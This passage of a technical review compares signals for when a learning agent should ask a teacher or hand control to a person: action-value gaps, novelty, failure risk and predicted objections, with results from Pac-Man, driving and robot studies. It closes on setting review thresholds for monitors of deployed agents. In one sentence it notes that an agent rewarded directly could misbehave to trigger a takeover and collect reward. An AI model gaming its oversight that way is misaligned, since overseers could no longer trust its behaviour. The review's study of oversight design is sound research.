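A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the learner does. Suppose a learner faces three states with two actions each, and a teacher can always say which action is better. Where the table gives two values for an action, the learner considers them equally likely. In state B, both actions have their higher values at the same time and their lower values at the same time, so left is always better by 1.

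| State | Value of left | Value of right | Estimated gap | Uncertainty (largest standard deviation) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 or 21 | 0 or 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 or 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A has the largest gap, B the most uncertainty, and C the highest value of asking. In A, the learner already knows that left is better, so asking wouldn't change its choice, even though a mistake would lose 10. In B, the learner doesn't know whether it is in a good position or a bad one, but it should go left either way. In C, without asking, it would go left and get 4. If it asks, half the time it will learn that right is worth 6, so its average result rises to 5. This increase of 1 is the expected value of information.

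This matches the formula for the benefit of review, with an error probability of 0.5, a loss of 2, a teacher who always corrects the error, and no penalty for asking. During training, that benefit is multiplied by the number of visits on which the learner uses the answer. If the learner remembers the answer and will face C 50 times, asking on the first visit is worth 50 in total.

Uncertainty would be a better guide here if the learner measured it for the difference between the two actions' values. That uncertainty is 0 in A and B and 3 in C. But both uncertainty and the value of asking depend on the learner's own beliefs, so a learner that is certain but wrong about A will calculate that asking about it has no value.

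Anand and Saisubramanian apply this idea to robots that must learn which side effects people mind. They call a state critical if feedback there would teach the robot a lot about side effects, regardless of its action-value gap. Their method sorts states into groups with similar features, asks about a sample from each group, and measures how much people's answers differ from the robot's earlier predictions. Groups with larger differences get more of the next round's questions, and every group gets at least one.

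In the vase example, the groups might be places with no vase, with a vase on carpet and with a vase on a hard floor. If the average surprise in these groups was 0, 0.2 and 0.6, they would get 1, 7 and 22 of the next 30 questions. Once the robot correctly predicts the damage on hard floors, that group's share falls, even though breaking a vase there is still just as bad. With a gap score that included the damage, questions would keep going to that group.

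In four simulated tasks, the method reduced side effects at least as much as the alternatives, including a version that chose states at random. Its weakness is that it asks very few questions about a group of states that has produced no surprises so far. If 1 in 100 states in such a group involves hidden damage, asking about one random state per round would take 69 rounds to reach a 50% chance of finding it.

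### Spending a fixed amount of advice

Torrey and Taylor's basic rule, importance advising, saves advice for states where the teacher's gap is large. They compared it with mistake correcting and two other rules. Early advising gives all the advice in the first states the student meets. Predictive advising works like mistake correcting, except that the teacher predicts the student's announcement using a model of the student, which it retrains after every game.

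The main test was Pac-Man, in which players collect pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase them. Each student trained for 1,000 games, and over that time the teacher could give it 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one good game. Students that used 16 simple features of the game could reach about 2,600 points a game, while those that used 7 carefully designed features could reach about 3,800.

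Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising. Importance advising had a smaller advantage over early advising, and in two of the six teacher-student pairings the difference wasn't statistically significant. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, so a team that has to choose a threshold in advance might do worse.

*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) repeated the comparison with the same two kinds of student. The table shows the average score over 1,000 training games.

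| Rule for giving advice | 16-feature student | 7-feature student |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 3,430 |

The weaker student gained 601 points from mistake correcting and 425 from early advising alone. Almost any advice helped this student, so the choice of states mattered less. The stronger student gained 350 points from mistake correcting but only 83 from importance advising, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no advice. For this already fairly competent learner, most of the benefit came from the teacher knowing when it was about to make a mistake.

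The advice budget also lasted longer when the teacher advised only on mistakes. With the same gap threshold for the stronger student, the budget ran out after about 30 games under importance advising and 240 under mistake correcting. The student was apparently choosing the right action in most of the states where the gap exceeded the threshold.

Predictive advising is useful when a student can't announce its next action, because the teacher predicts that action instead. In most of Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man teacher-student pairings, the teacher predicted the student's move correctly 79% to 86% of the time, and predictive advising beat importance advising. When a 7-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, the teacher's prediction accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

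The student's actions were even harder to predict in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The teacher, which could give 100 pieces of advice, correctly predicted the student's choice among three actions only 44% to 59% of the time, and predictive advising no longer beat importance advising. Importance advising and mistake correcting still had small advantages, even though no single move determines success or failure. Estimating where the agent will go wrong can therefore make the action-value gap much more useful for choosing states, but a poor estimate may not help at all.

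The same advice can also help one student more than another, depending on how each learns. Torrey and Taylor found that students benefited much less from advice if they started with high values for every action. Those students kept trying actions they hadn't explored and delayed repeating the ones the teacher had recommended.

### Whose action values?

A trained teacher's action values avoid the errors of a beginner's estimates, but using them relies on two assumptions that may not fit the student. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that the teacher's values are calculated as if the student will follow the teacher's policy after taking the advice. A move towards a crowded corner might be excellent for an expert who can escape but terrible for a beginner who can't. Using the gap also assumes that the student would take the worst action without advice.

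The first assumption may help explain why the best player wasn't the best teacher. Fachantidis and colleagues trained six agents that differed in how they weighed future rewards, and had each one advise students at every fourth step. The best player averaged 3,634 points. The two best teachers averaged 2,608 and 2,493 when they played alone, but their scores varied least relative to their own averages. Advice from some of the other agents made certain students worse. Occasional advice has to be good whatever the student does next, and consistent scores may be a better sign of such advice than a high average.

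To replace the second assumption, Fachantidis and colleagues trained a teacher to decide when to advise, with a reward equal to the value of the advised action minus the value of the student's intended action. This reward is closer to the benefit of advice than the gap is. But with the stronger student, the method scored 3,222, well below mistake correcting with a hand-tuned threshold. The student kept changing as it learned, so the same advice could earn the teacher different rewards. A version that subtracted the value of the worst action instead scored slightly higher, at 3,235.

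A more basic problem for human teachers is that they have to watch the student to know when to advise it. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) divided the work between student and teacher. The student asked for attention when the gap in its own action values exceeded 50. The teacher then looked at the state and corrected the student if the teacher's gap exceeded 200 and the student was about to choose the wrong action. After giving advice, the teacher kept watching until the student no longer needed help.

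The experiments used Pac-Man, with a trained agent as the teacher and students that had already trained alone for 100 games. The students learned about as well as they did with a teacher that watched constantly, and the teacher assessed 64,711 states instead of 72,382, or 11% fewer. The reduction grew to about 92,000 states when the students had trained alone for 300 games, probably because their own action-value gaps had become more accurate. But the teaching period was about 50 games longer for the less experienced students, so the method would suit someone who is present anyway, such as a driver, better than an expert hired for a day.

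A beginner's gap worked as a first filter because it rarely missed an important state. It also flagged many unimportant states, but the teacher could reject them. Students that asked for attention at random half the time learned less and took up more of the teacher's time. Asking when the student's gap was *small*, which Clouse took as a sign of low confidence, and asking in unfamiliar states both did even worse than asking at random. Both rules tended to pick states that the teacher considered unimportant, so the teacher usually gave no advice.

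The design of the test partly explains this result, because the teacher advised only where its own gap was large. When the student alone decided when to ask, and the teacher did not check whether the state was important, the three rules did not differ significantly. The student then learned much less under all three than under constant monitoring. After 200 games with the teacher, the average score was 3,056 with constant monitoring and mistake correcting, and at most 2,688 with any other rule.

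A learner's own gap can be small even in important states. In another experiment, Amir and colleagues first trained students in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, which let the player eat ghosts for a short time. When the pellets returned, students without a teacher never learned to use them, because they had already learned to give the pellets little value. Asking in unfamiliar states did relatively better here, since the states near power pellets were both new and important. Asking where the student's own gap was large still did best when combined with the teacher's filter.

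A team reviewing a deployed agent rarely has a better-trained teacher to supply the gap, because it would normally deploy the teacher instead. Amir and colleagues' division of work would suit a team whose teacher is too slow or expensive to run at every step. Without such a teacher, the success of importance advising is only weak evidence that the agent's own gap will work.

### When the learner's values are poor

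Early in training, the learner may have no trustworthy action values. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, object that most rules for requesting advice rely entirely on the learner's own estimates, which are least accurate when advice is most useful. They propose that, before training starts, a person should identify the parts of the environment likely to need more advice. The learner can combine these hints with any existing rule for asking.

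A simple way to do this would be to multiply the learner's score by a weight that the person sets for each region. Suppose an untrained robot estimates a gap of 0.2 at a narrow passage between cliffs and, because of noise, a gap of 1 on open ground. With a weight of 10 for the passage and 1 for open ground, the passage's score rises to 2 and the robot asks about it first. The person sets these weights only once, although the robot may cross the passage thousands of times.

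*Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning* supported the approach with experiments in two environments. But hints can only cover dangers that people foresee. The robot may also need to ask many questions in a region at first and few once it has learned to cross it, so a developer could reduce the weights as the robot's estimates improve.

Another way to handle poor value estimates is to ask for advice in states where the learner is uncertain. In the intersection study by Abouelazm and colleagues, the simulated car requested advice when its critics disagreed unusually strongly or the outcome was unusually random. The expert giving the advice was a rule-based program that could see all the traffic, including vehicles hidden from the car.

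The length of each piece of advice mattered. In fairly dense traffic, the car crossed successfully in 67.0% of tests after training without advice and in 67.3% after training with one step of advice per request. Its success rate was 73.5% when, during training, it followed the expert for five steps and then had to drive alone for at least five. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that one step of a maneuver doesn't show the learner how to complete it.

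In these results, the car could receive advice during up to half of training. When the limit rose to three quarters, the success rate fell to 64.2%, lower than without any advice, apparently because the car had come to depend on the expert. The averages come from only three training runs per setting, with standard deviations of around 4 or 5 percentage points. The comparisons also don't include advice at random moments, so some of the improvement may come from seeing good driving, regardless of when the advice was given.

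The two kinds of uncertainty also give different reasons to ask the expert. When the critics disagree, the agent can learn from the answer and use it later. If the car can't see behind a parked truck, the expert's answer may prevent a crash now, but it can't teach the car to see what is there. It might therefore be worth asking every time the car reaches such a state.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

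All these experiments let the learner try again after a failure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that gets only one attempt. At each step, it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The learner's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities:

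chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μ₁ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at the first step and T is the number of steps. The learner never observes these probabilities. It should survive nearly as often as the mentor, and the share of steps at which it asks should fall towards zero as T grows.

To apply past answers to new situations, the learner needs some link between them. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in a similar situation adds little risk. The added risk is at most L times the distance between the two, where L is a constant.

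Even with this assumption, the paper proves that no method works in every case. If the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question falls to zero as the run gets longer, then in some environments the learner's chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents situations as points on a line and divides the line into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky. Which one is safe varies independently from section to section, so asking about one section doesn't help the learner with the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, and elsewhere the learner can only guess. It will choose the risky action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025 each time,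 so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

If the gap measures how much one wrong action reduces the chance of survival when every later action is safe, it never exceeds 0.00005 in this example. A reviewer looking at any single decision would reasonably call it unimportant. As with the robot walking towards a ledge, the danger comes from the huge number of small mistakes, but here no single step ever becomes critical.

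The result changes if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The set of rules the mentor might be using must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which those rules can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" belongs to a set with a VC dimension of 1, because no rule in the set brakes for a far obstacle and ignores a near one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose each situation freely, the proof needs a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.

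Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give a method that lets both the extra risk of catastrophe and the rate of questions approach zero:

1. The learner gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following. It asks at random from time to time and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor's answer.
2. At each step, it picks a rule according to the weights and checks which action that rule recommends.
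3. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If even this one is too different, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

The weights limit how often the learner chooses the wrong action, and the similarity test limits how much harm each mistake can do. If a learner makes 200 mistakes and each adds at most 0.00001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.002. The similarity test is therefore a kind of limit on the stakes that doesn't depend on learned action values.

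The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards and lets actions permanently change which states the learner can reach. In their example, one untried action leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and another leads to "Hell", where they are low forever. The true gap between the two actions is enormous, but a learner without help cannot estimate it. Once the learner is in Hell, the gap is zero, as in any lost position. Under some earlier theories, that learner would count as successful, because its actions are compared only with the best ones available in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows its own path, so the wrong first choice counts as a loss at every later step.

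The guarantee on total loss and the number of questions builds on the 2024 model. In that model, any learner with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor over a long run, given the same kinds of conditions on similarity and the mentor's rules.

The number of questions is still a serious practical problem. Plaut and colleagues' bound on it grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With every other factor set to 1, a learner with a million steps would ask at about 3% of them in one dimension, 10% in two and 53% in ten. In ten dimensions, the rate would reach 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Starting with recorded examples could reduce the number considerably. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody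 has for camera images or text, and they say the method isn't ready for practical use.

These results count against using the gap alone, though they don't show that it is useless. If a team will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over a million unchecked steps, the average risk per step must be no more than about one in 100 million. Learned action values are far too inaccurate to confirm that a gap is that small. A rule based only on the gap would also keep prompting questions about a cliff edge long after the learner had learned what to do there, and it could miss an untried action that leads somewhere much worse.

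Asking in every unfamiliar state has the opposite fault. Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man students, for example, requested help in new places that didn't matter. A learner could combine the two approaches by asking in unfamiliar states unless a trained teacher's action values or a person's hints give good reason to think every action there is harmless. A small gap between the learner's own action values shouldn't count as a good reason, because in an unfamiliar state that gap is mostly a guess. The learner should also keep asking a few questions at random in familiar states, as Plaut and colleagues' method does, to find mistakes it has no reason to suspect.

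## Handing control to a person in robotics and driving

When a working robot or car needs help, a person usually takes over the controls for a while instead of checking a single action. Few methods for timing these handovers use the action-value gap. Most use learned values to estimate whether the robot's chosen action will lead to failure or whether a person would object to it.

### Who decides when to switch

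In human-gated control, a person watches the robot and takes over when they think it is necessary. In robot-gated control, the robot signals when a person should take over, and the person can do other work until then.

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) had people train agents using human-gated control in several simulators, including the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A person pressed a button to take over, and the program recorded both the person's action and the one the agent would have taken. People mostly intervened when an accident seemed near or the agent was performing poorly. A person can therefore weigh the stakes and the likelihood of error together, but must watch the agent constantly to do so.

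Robot-gated control removes the watching but adds interruptions. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

burden = number of handovers × (time lost in switching + human actions per handover)

If switching takes as long as 10 actions, ten handovers of 2 actions each take 120 steps in total, while one handover of 20 actions takes 30. The agent should therefore request help when a longer period of it would be useful.

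### Gap, novelty and failure risk

A handover helps if the person is more likely than the robot to finish the task from the current state:

gain from a handover = person's chance of success − robot's chance of success

Failure risk is one minus the robot's chance of success. If the person almost always succeeds, the gain from handing them control is close to the failure risk. The action-value gap instead measures how much one action could matter if the robot stayed in control afterwards.

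The table uses invented figures for a robot that threads a ring onto a peg. The person can act only by steering the arm, and succeeds 98% of the time if the arm can still reach the ring.

| Situation | Robot's chance of success after its chosen, best and worst actions | Gap | Failure risk | Novelty | Gain from a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring well aligned with the peg | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Low | 0.03 |
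| Ring badly aligned | 0.30, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Low | 0.68 |
| Arm in empty space, in an unfamiliar position | 0.95, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | High | 0.03 |
| Ring out of the arm's reach | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Low | 0 |

The action-value gap is largest when the ring is well aligned and the robot needs almost no help. Failure risk correctly ranks the badly aligned ring above the well-aligned one, but it is highest when the ring is out of reach and the person can't help either. Novelty flags the arm in empty space, where nearly any action would do. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best action can be obvious in an unseen state, and that choices can still matter in familiar ones.

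When the ring is badly aligned, even the best single action gives the robot only a 50% chance of success, because the robot then resumes control and may repeat its mistake. A handover replaces a series of actions, so a score based on one action can greatly understate the handover's value.

Failure risk can also reveal some mistakes that an agent's own action values don't show. Many robots learn to act by copying people, and a separate critic estimates the value of the actions they choose. Because the robot doesn't use the critic's values to choose actions, the critic can assign a low value to the robot's choice.

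### ThriftyDAgger: novelty first, then failure risk

Hoque and colleagues' robot starts by imitating recorded demonstrations and adds people's later corrections to its training data. It decides when to ask for help as follows:

1. Several policies train on different random samples of the human data. Novelty is the variance of the actions they propose, averaged over the parts of the action, such as movement in each direction.
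2. A critic estimates the discounted chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes its chosen action and then continues alone. Failure risk is one minus this estimate.
3. If novelty is above its threshold, the robot asks for help whatever the failure risk. The critic has little relevant data in such states, so its estimate may be wrong.
4. If the state is familiar, the robot asks for help only when failure risk is above its own threshold.
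5. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the failure risk has fallen below a stricter threshold.

The novelty test comes from an earlier method, Ensemble-DAgger, which hands control to a person when the actions proposed by a set of policies differ by more than a fixed amount. Hoque and colleagues added failure risk because some familiar situations require precision, such as placing an object on a shelf without knocking over its neighbors. They also argue against measuring risk by the difference between the robot's action and the person's, because a large difference may be harmless while a gripper moves through open space, whereas a small one can ruin a grasp.

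The discount in the critic's estimate can inflate the estimated failure risk and make the start of a long task look dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has an estimated chance of success of 0.37, and so an estimated failure risk of 0.63. Ten steps from the goal, the estimated risk is 0.10. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this effect.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. Each robot began with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps with help from a person at a keyboard. SafeDAgger hands control to the person when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the person's, and LazyDAgger is a version in which the person keeps control for longer. The training figures below cover only successful episodes.

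| Method | Successes without help, out of 100 | Handovers per training episode | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without failure risk | 49 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| Human-gated control | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |

Both signals seem useful, since removing either one reduced successes from 73 to 49. But the version without failure risk received less than a fifth as many human actions per episode as the full method, so it may have done worse partly because it had less human data to learn from.

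By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened the person less than SafeDAgger only if each switch took longer than about 8 actions. The break-even point against human-gated control was about 38 actions, but this excludes the time the person spent watching.

When the trained robots could ask for help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 for the version without the failure-risk criterion and 12 for the version without the novelty criterion. The last result fits the rule that the critic's estimate should be trusted only in familiar states. But the samples are small, and each version had trained a different robot.

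Hoque and colleagues set each of the two triggers to fire at 1% of steps. The novelty trigger fired at 1.15% and the failure-risk trigger at 0.79%. Together they interrupted the person at 1.94% of steps, nearly twice the 1% that someone might expect from the setting.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. With human-gated control, they only watched the robots. Each session lasted 350 steps.

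| Method | Tasks completed | Handovers | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| Human-gated control | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | Not applicable |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |

ThriftyDAgger completed 80% more tasks than the next best methods and left people more time for the game. But people still controlled a robot for about half of the 350 steps, so one person could not supervise many more robots of this quality.

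The method also worked on a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs using camera images. Without help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for human-gated control and none for a robot trained only on the original demonstrations. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance. With help, both interactive methods succeeded every time.

### Predicting when a person would object

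Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that policies often don't disagree at the same moments an expert would step in. In one of their driving examples, the expert intervened when the car in front turned suddenly, but Ensemble-DAgger's disagreement score gave no warning. In another, the score triggered a request for help on a curve that a more skilled agent was already handling correctly.

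Their method, AIM, learns to predict the expert's objections. It trains a proxy value, which has the form of an action value but measures likely disagreement instead of reward. The training labels are:

- −1 for the action the expert took
- +1 for the action the agent would take in the same state, if it differs from the expert's by more than a set limit

A high proxy value means the expert would probably object. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions get the +1 label, and it makes fewer requests.

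These labels cover only states where the expert has acted. AIM uses temporal-difference learning to spread the values to other states, including earlier ones. It moves each proxy value toward γ times the highest proxy value in the next state. With γ at 0.99, an objection with a value of 1 ten steps ahead can raise the current value to 0.90, so the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake. But because the published formula uses the highest value among all next actions, AIM may also ask for help because of a bad action that the agent is unlikely to take.

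AIM adapts Peng and colleagues' method, which gives the person's action a value of +1 and the overruled action −1, then trains the agent to choose actions with high values. If the agent were rewarded directly instead, the program could apply only the positive reward, because it has no record of what would have followed the overruled action. The agent could then get that reward by behaving badly until the person takes over.

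Cai and colleagues compared the methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and MiniGrid, where an agent opens doors to reach a goal. They allowed each method up to 2,000 steps of expert time. For robot-gated methods, they counted only the steps on which the expert was in control.

| Method | MetaDrive success rate | MiniGrid success rate | Expert steps used in MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.82 | 0.63 | About 400 |
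| Ensemble-DAgger | 0.60 | 0.38 | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 0.42 | 2,000 |
| The expert alone | 0.84 | 0.78 | Not applicable |

In MetaDrive, the expert controlled 24% of steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage seems to come from better timing rather than from asking for less help. When the proxy values were not spread to earlier states, AIM's success rate fell to 0.57.

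The main weakness of this evidence is that trained neural policies stood in for people in every experiment, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. In the opening runs, the simulated expert intervened whenever its action differed enough from the agent's, the same rule AIM uses for its labels. Real people may let harmless differences pass and react late to dangerous ones, so their interventions could be harder to predict.

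AIM also assumes the expert is right. Suppose a car could safely overtake a slow vehicle, but a cautious expert would stay behind it. AIM would learn to treat overtaking as a reason to ask for help, even if overtaking was the better choice.

### Mistakes that the robot cannot undo

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), study agents that can enter irreversible states, which they can't leave without outside help. For example, a robot arm may push an object off a table. One part of their method tries to prevent such mistakes, and another detects them.

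To prevent irreversible states, the method gives a very low value to any action that leads to one, so the agent learns to choose other actions. For example, if ordinary rewards are never below 0, the penalty is 0.1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, such an action is worth −10.

A classifier estimates the chance that the current state is still reversible, and the agent asks a person to reset the scene when this estimate falls below 0.5. Xie and colleagues call these requests proactive because nobody has to keep checking whether the agent is stuck, but the agent has probably already made the mistake by the time it asks.

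People label past states to train the classifier. Since every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, they can find the first irreversible state in a recording by repeatedly checking the midpoint of the remaining section. A recording of 25,000 steps needs only about 15 labels.

In two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the agents asked for 80 and 124 resets, or about one for every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues didn't test the method on a real robot. They warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, classifier errors could greatly delay the next request.

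The action-value gap might give an earlier warning. Just before the object falls, the penalty should create a large gap between the value of pushing it over the edge and the value of moving it back. Once the object has fallen, the gap would be close to zero. A monitor could use the earlier gap to request help before the fall, if the critic had already learned about the edge. Xie and colleagues didn't test this because they use the penalized values only to guide the agent's actions.

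### Tests with real robots and operators

Recent systems for real robots often look for visible signs of failure instead of comparing action values. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a model that estimates the robot's progress on a task from camera images. The robot asks for help when this estimate drops sharply, as it might after the robot drops an object, or stops rising over a longer period. The same settings work for different robots and tasks because the method doesn't use the internal workings of the robot's policy.

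Diff-DAgger hands control to a person when the robot's policy is uncertain about its proposed action. Researchers tested it on a real robot arm, with people correcting the arm's actions by remote control. The table shows the percentage of 20 attempts per task that succeeded without help after two rounds of training.

| Task | Before corrections | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
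| Stack one block on another | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 49 | 64 | 53 | 55 |

Reward-DAgger succeeded most often, in 51 of 80 attempts, compared with 42 for ThriftyDAgger and 44 for Diff-DAgger. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also report that the two older methods often triggered requests for help during successful runs, especially early in training, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

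A further score combined success with human effort. For the real robot, this score relied on an annotator's judgment of whether a person could still have rescued the task when the alarm went off, rather than on completed rescues.

The method's main limitation is that it reacts only once the robot shows signs of failing. A robot can repeat failed grasps for several seconds before it signals for help. In four simulated tasks, Li and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the share of failed runs the monitor flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone. At settings with at least 95% accuracy, alarms in failed runs came, on average, 30% to 45% of the way through the time allowed. That may be early enough to pick up a dropped block, but a warning after a car has started to skid may be useless.

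*Asking for Help* (2023) describes a simpler rule that uses a learned value. The robot stops and asks for help when the estimated value of its state stays below a threshold for a set number of camera frames. Waiting filters out brief errors in the estimate but delays the request. The rule depends on how good the robot's state is, not on how much its available actions differ in value.

Other robots first try to continue alone. The robot in *Recova* (2026) attempts a learned recovery if it has disturbed the scene. If it has stalled without disturbing anything, an operator demonstrates the task. After two interventions in a row, a person carries out the whole next attempt, which prevents an endless cycle of failure and recovery. One operator can supervise several robots because they need a person only at these handovers.

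In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a trash-collecting robot calls a remote operator after a physical action fails. Operators picked up a dropped bottle and a piece of paper that the robot's vision system had missed. With this help, the robot made more progress than it did alone. But an operator caused two robots to collide while returning one to its starting position. A handover can introduce new errors, and the simple formula for its gain counts them only if the person's chance of success includes them.

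### How the gap compares

In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared a version of the action-value gap directly with another signal. They trained simulated cars in MetaDrive with a teacher that could take over. They adapted Torrey and Taylor's importance advising by calculating the gap from several actions sampled from the teacher's policy.

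Their own rule, TS2C, compares the teacher's expected value with that of the student's intended behavior:

difference = teacher's expected value − student's expected value

The teacher takes over if this difference is too large, or if several critics disagree too much about the value of the student's behavior. In the overtaking example, suppose staying behind is worth 10 and overtaking 12. The difference is −2, so the student can overtake if the critics agree. The gap rule would hand control to the teacher whenever its values were far enough apart, even if the student was about to do something better.

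Xue and colleagues used teachers of high, medium and low ability. Students trained with TS2C performed well within about 200,000 steps, whichever teacher they had. Students trained with the gap rule did much worse under the medium- and low-ability teachers, whose ability limited what the students learned. TS2C students also crashed and left the lane less often during training.

This is evidence against using the gap alone when the overseer may be wrong, but it isn't a clean test of the gap as a warning signal. TS2C also used disagreement among critics and penalized students for causing a takeover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the gap. Sampling only the teacher's likely actions could also miss a disastrous action and make the gap too small. The teachers were neural policies, and the experiment measured how well students learned, not how many failures a human reviewer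 would prevent.

Small differences at each step can add up. If TS2C tolerates a loss of 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, Xue and colleagues' bound allows a total loss of up to 10 relative to the teacher, even with exact values and no disagreement test. A low threshold is therefore still important in long tasks.

Comparing two proposed actions has also worked with real people, although in that study the machine corrected the person. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) had eight people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that replaced a person's action only when its own had a higher value for every possible landing site.

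| Control | Successful landings | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% |
| Copilot active only when its action is better | 91.7% | 8.2% |

The selective copilot helped people land far more often, though it allowed more crashes than the constant copilot. It relied on action values from an expert program trained in the simulator. Those values were poor in unfamiliar states unless training started from varied positions.

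A monitor that calls a human operator can't easily use this method, because it would need the operator's action before deciding whether to interrupt them. ThriftyDAgger avoids this problem by estimating failure risk, and AIM by predicting disagreement. Both need only the robot's proposed action to decide whether to ask, but their estimates may not accurately reflect how much the person could help.

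Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments were more favorable to the gap. Asking for help when the gap was large worked better than asking when the state was unfamiliar, but only when a trained teacher then checked each request. The gap may therefore help narrow the search for decisions to review, if something else then checks the chosen action.

None of these studies compared the gap, novelty and failure risk by having real operators intervene equally often under each signal. Such a test would use the same robot and critic for all three. For now, failure risk is the better-supported trigger for a handover in familiar states, and novelty is a useful warning that the critic may be unreliable. The gap can be useful alongside failure risk, but the robotics evidence doesn't support using it alone to decide when to call a person.

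## Setting the threshold and the reviewers' workload

A score ranks decisions, but a monitor also needs a threshold above which it flags a decision for a person to review. A team can set the threshold from the number of decisions people have time to check or from what each check is worth. Either way, the team has to allow for workload, because people who get more flags may check each one less carefully.

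### Two ways to set a threshold

The quantile rule sets the threshold from the review budget. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and people can check 200, the monitor should flag the top 2%, so the threshold is the 98th percentile of recent scores. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, works this way. The supervisor chooses only the share of steps on which the robot may request help, and the program finds the matching percentile among the states the robot has already visited.

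Estimating a high percentile accurately takes many scores. In a sample of 500, the 98th percentile is roughly the tenth-highest score. Even if the scores are independent, a threshold set there could flag anywhere from about 1% to 3.4% of new decisions, or 100 to 340 a day. With 50,000 scores, the range narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%.

The scores should also come from tasks that the monitor hasn't learned from. *LEASH* (2026), a system that decides when a computer-using agent should escalate, divides its reference tasks into ten groups and scores each group with an estimator fitted to the other nine. An estimator is usually less uncertain about tasks it was fitted to, so a threshold based on those tasks would be too low and produce too many flags.

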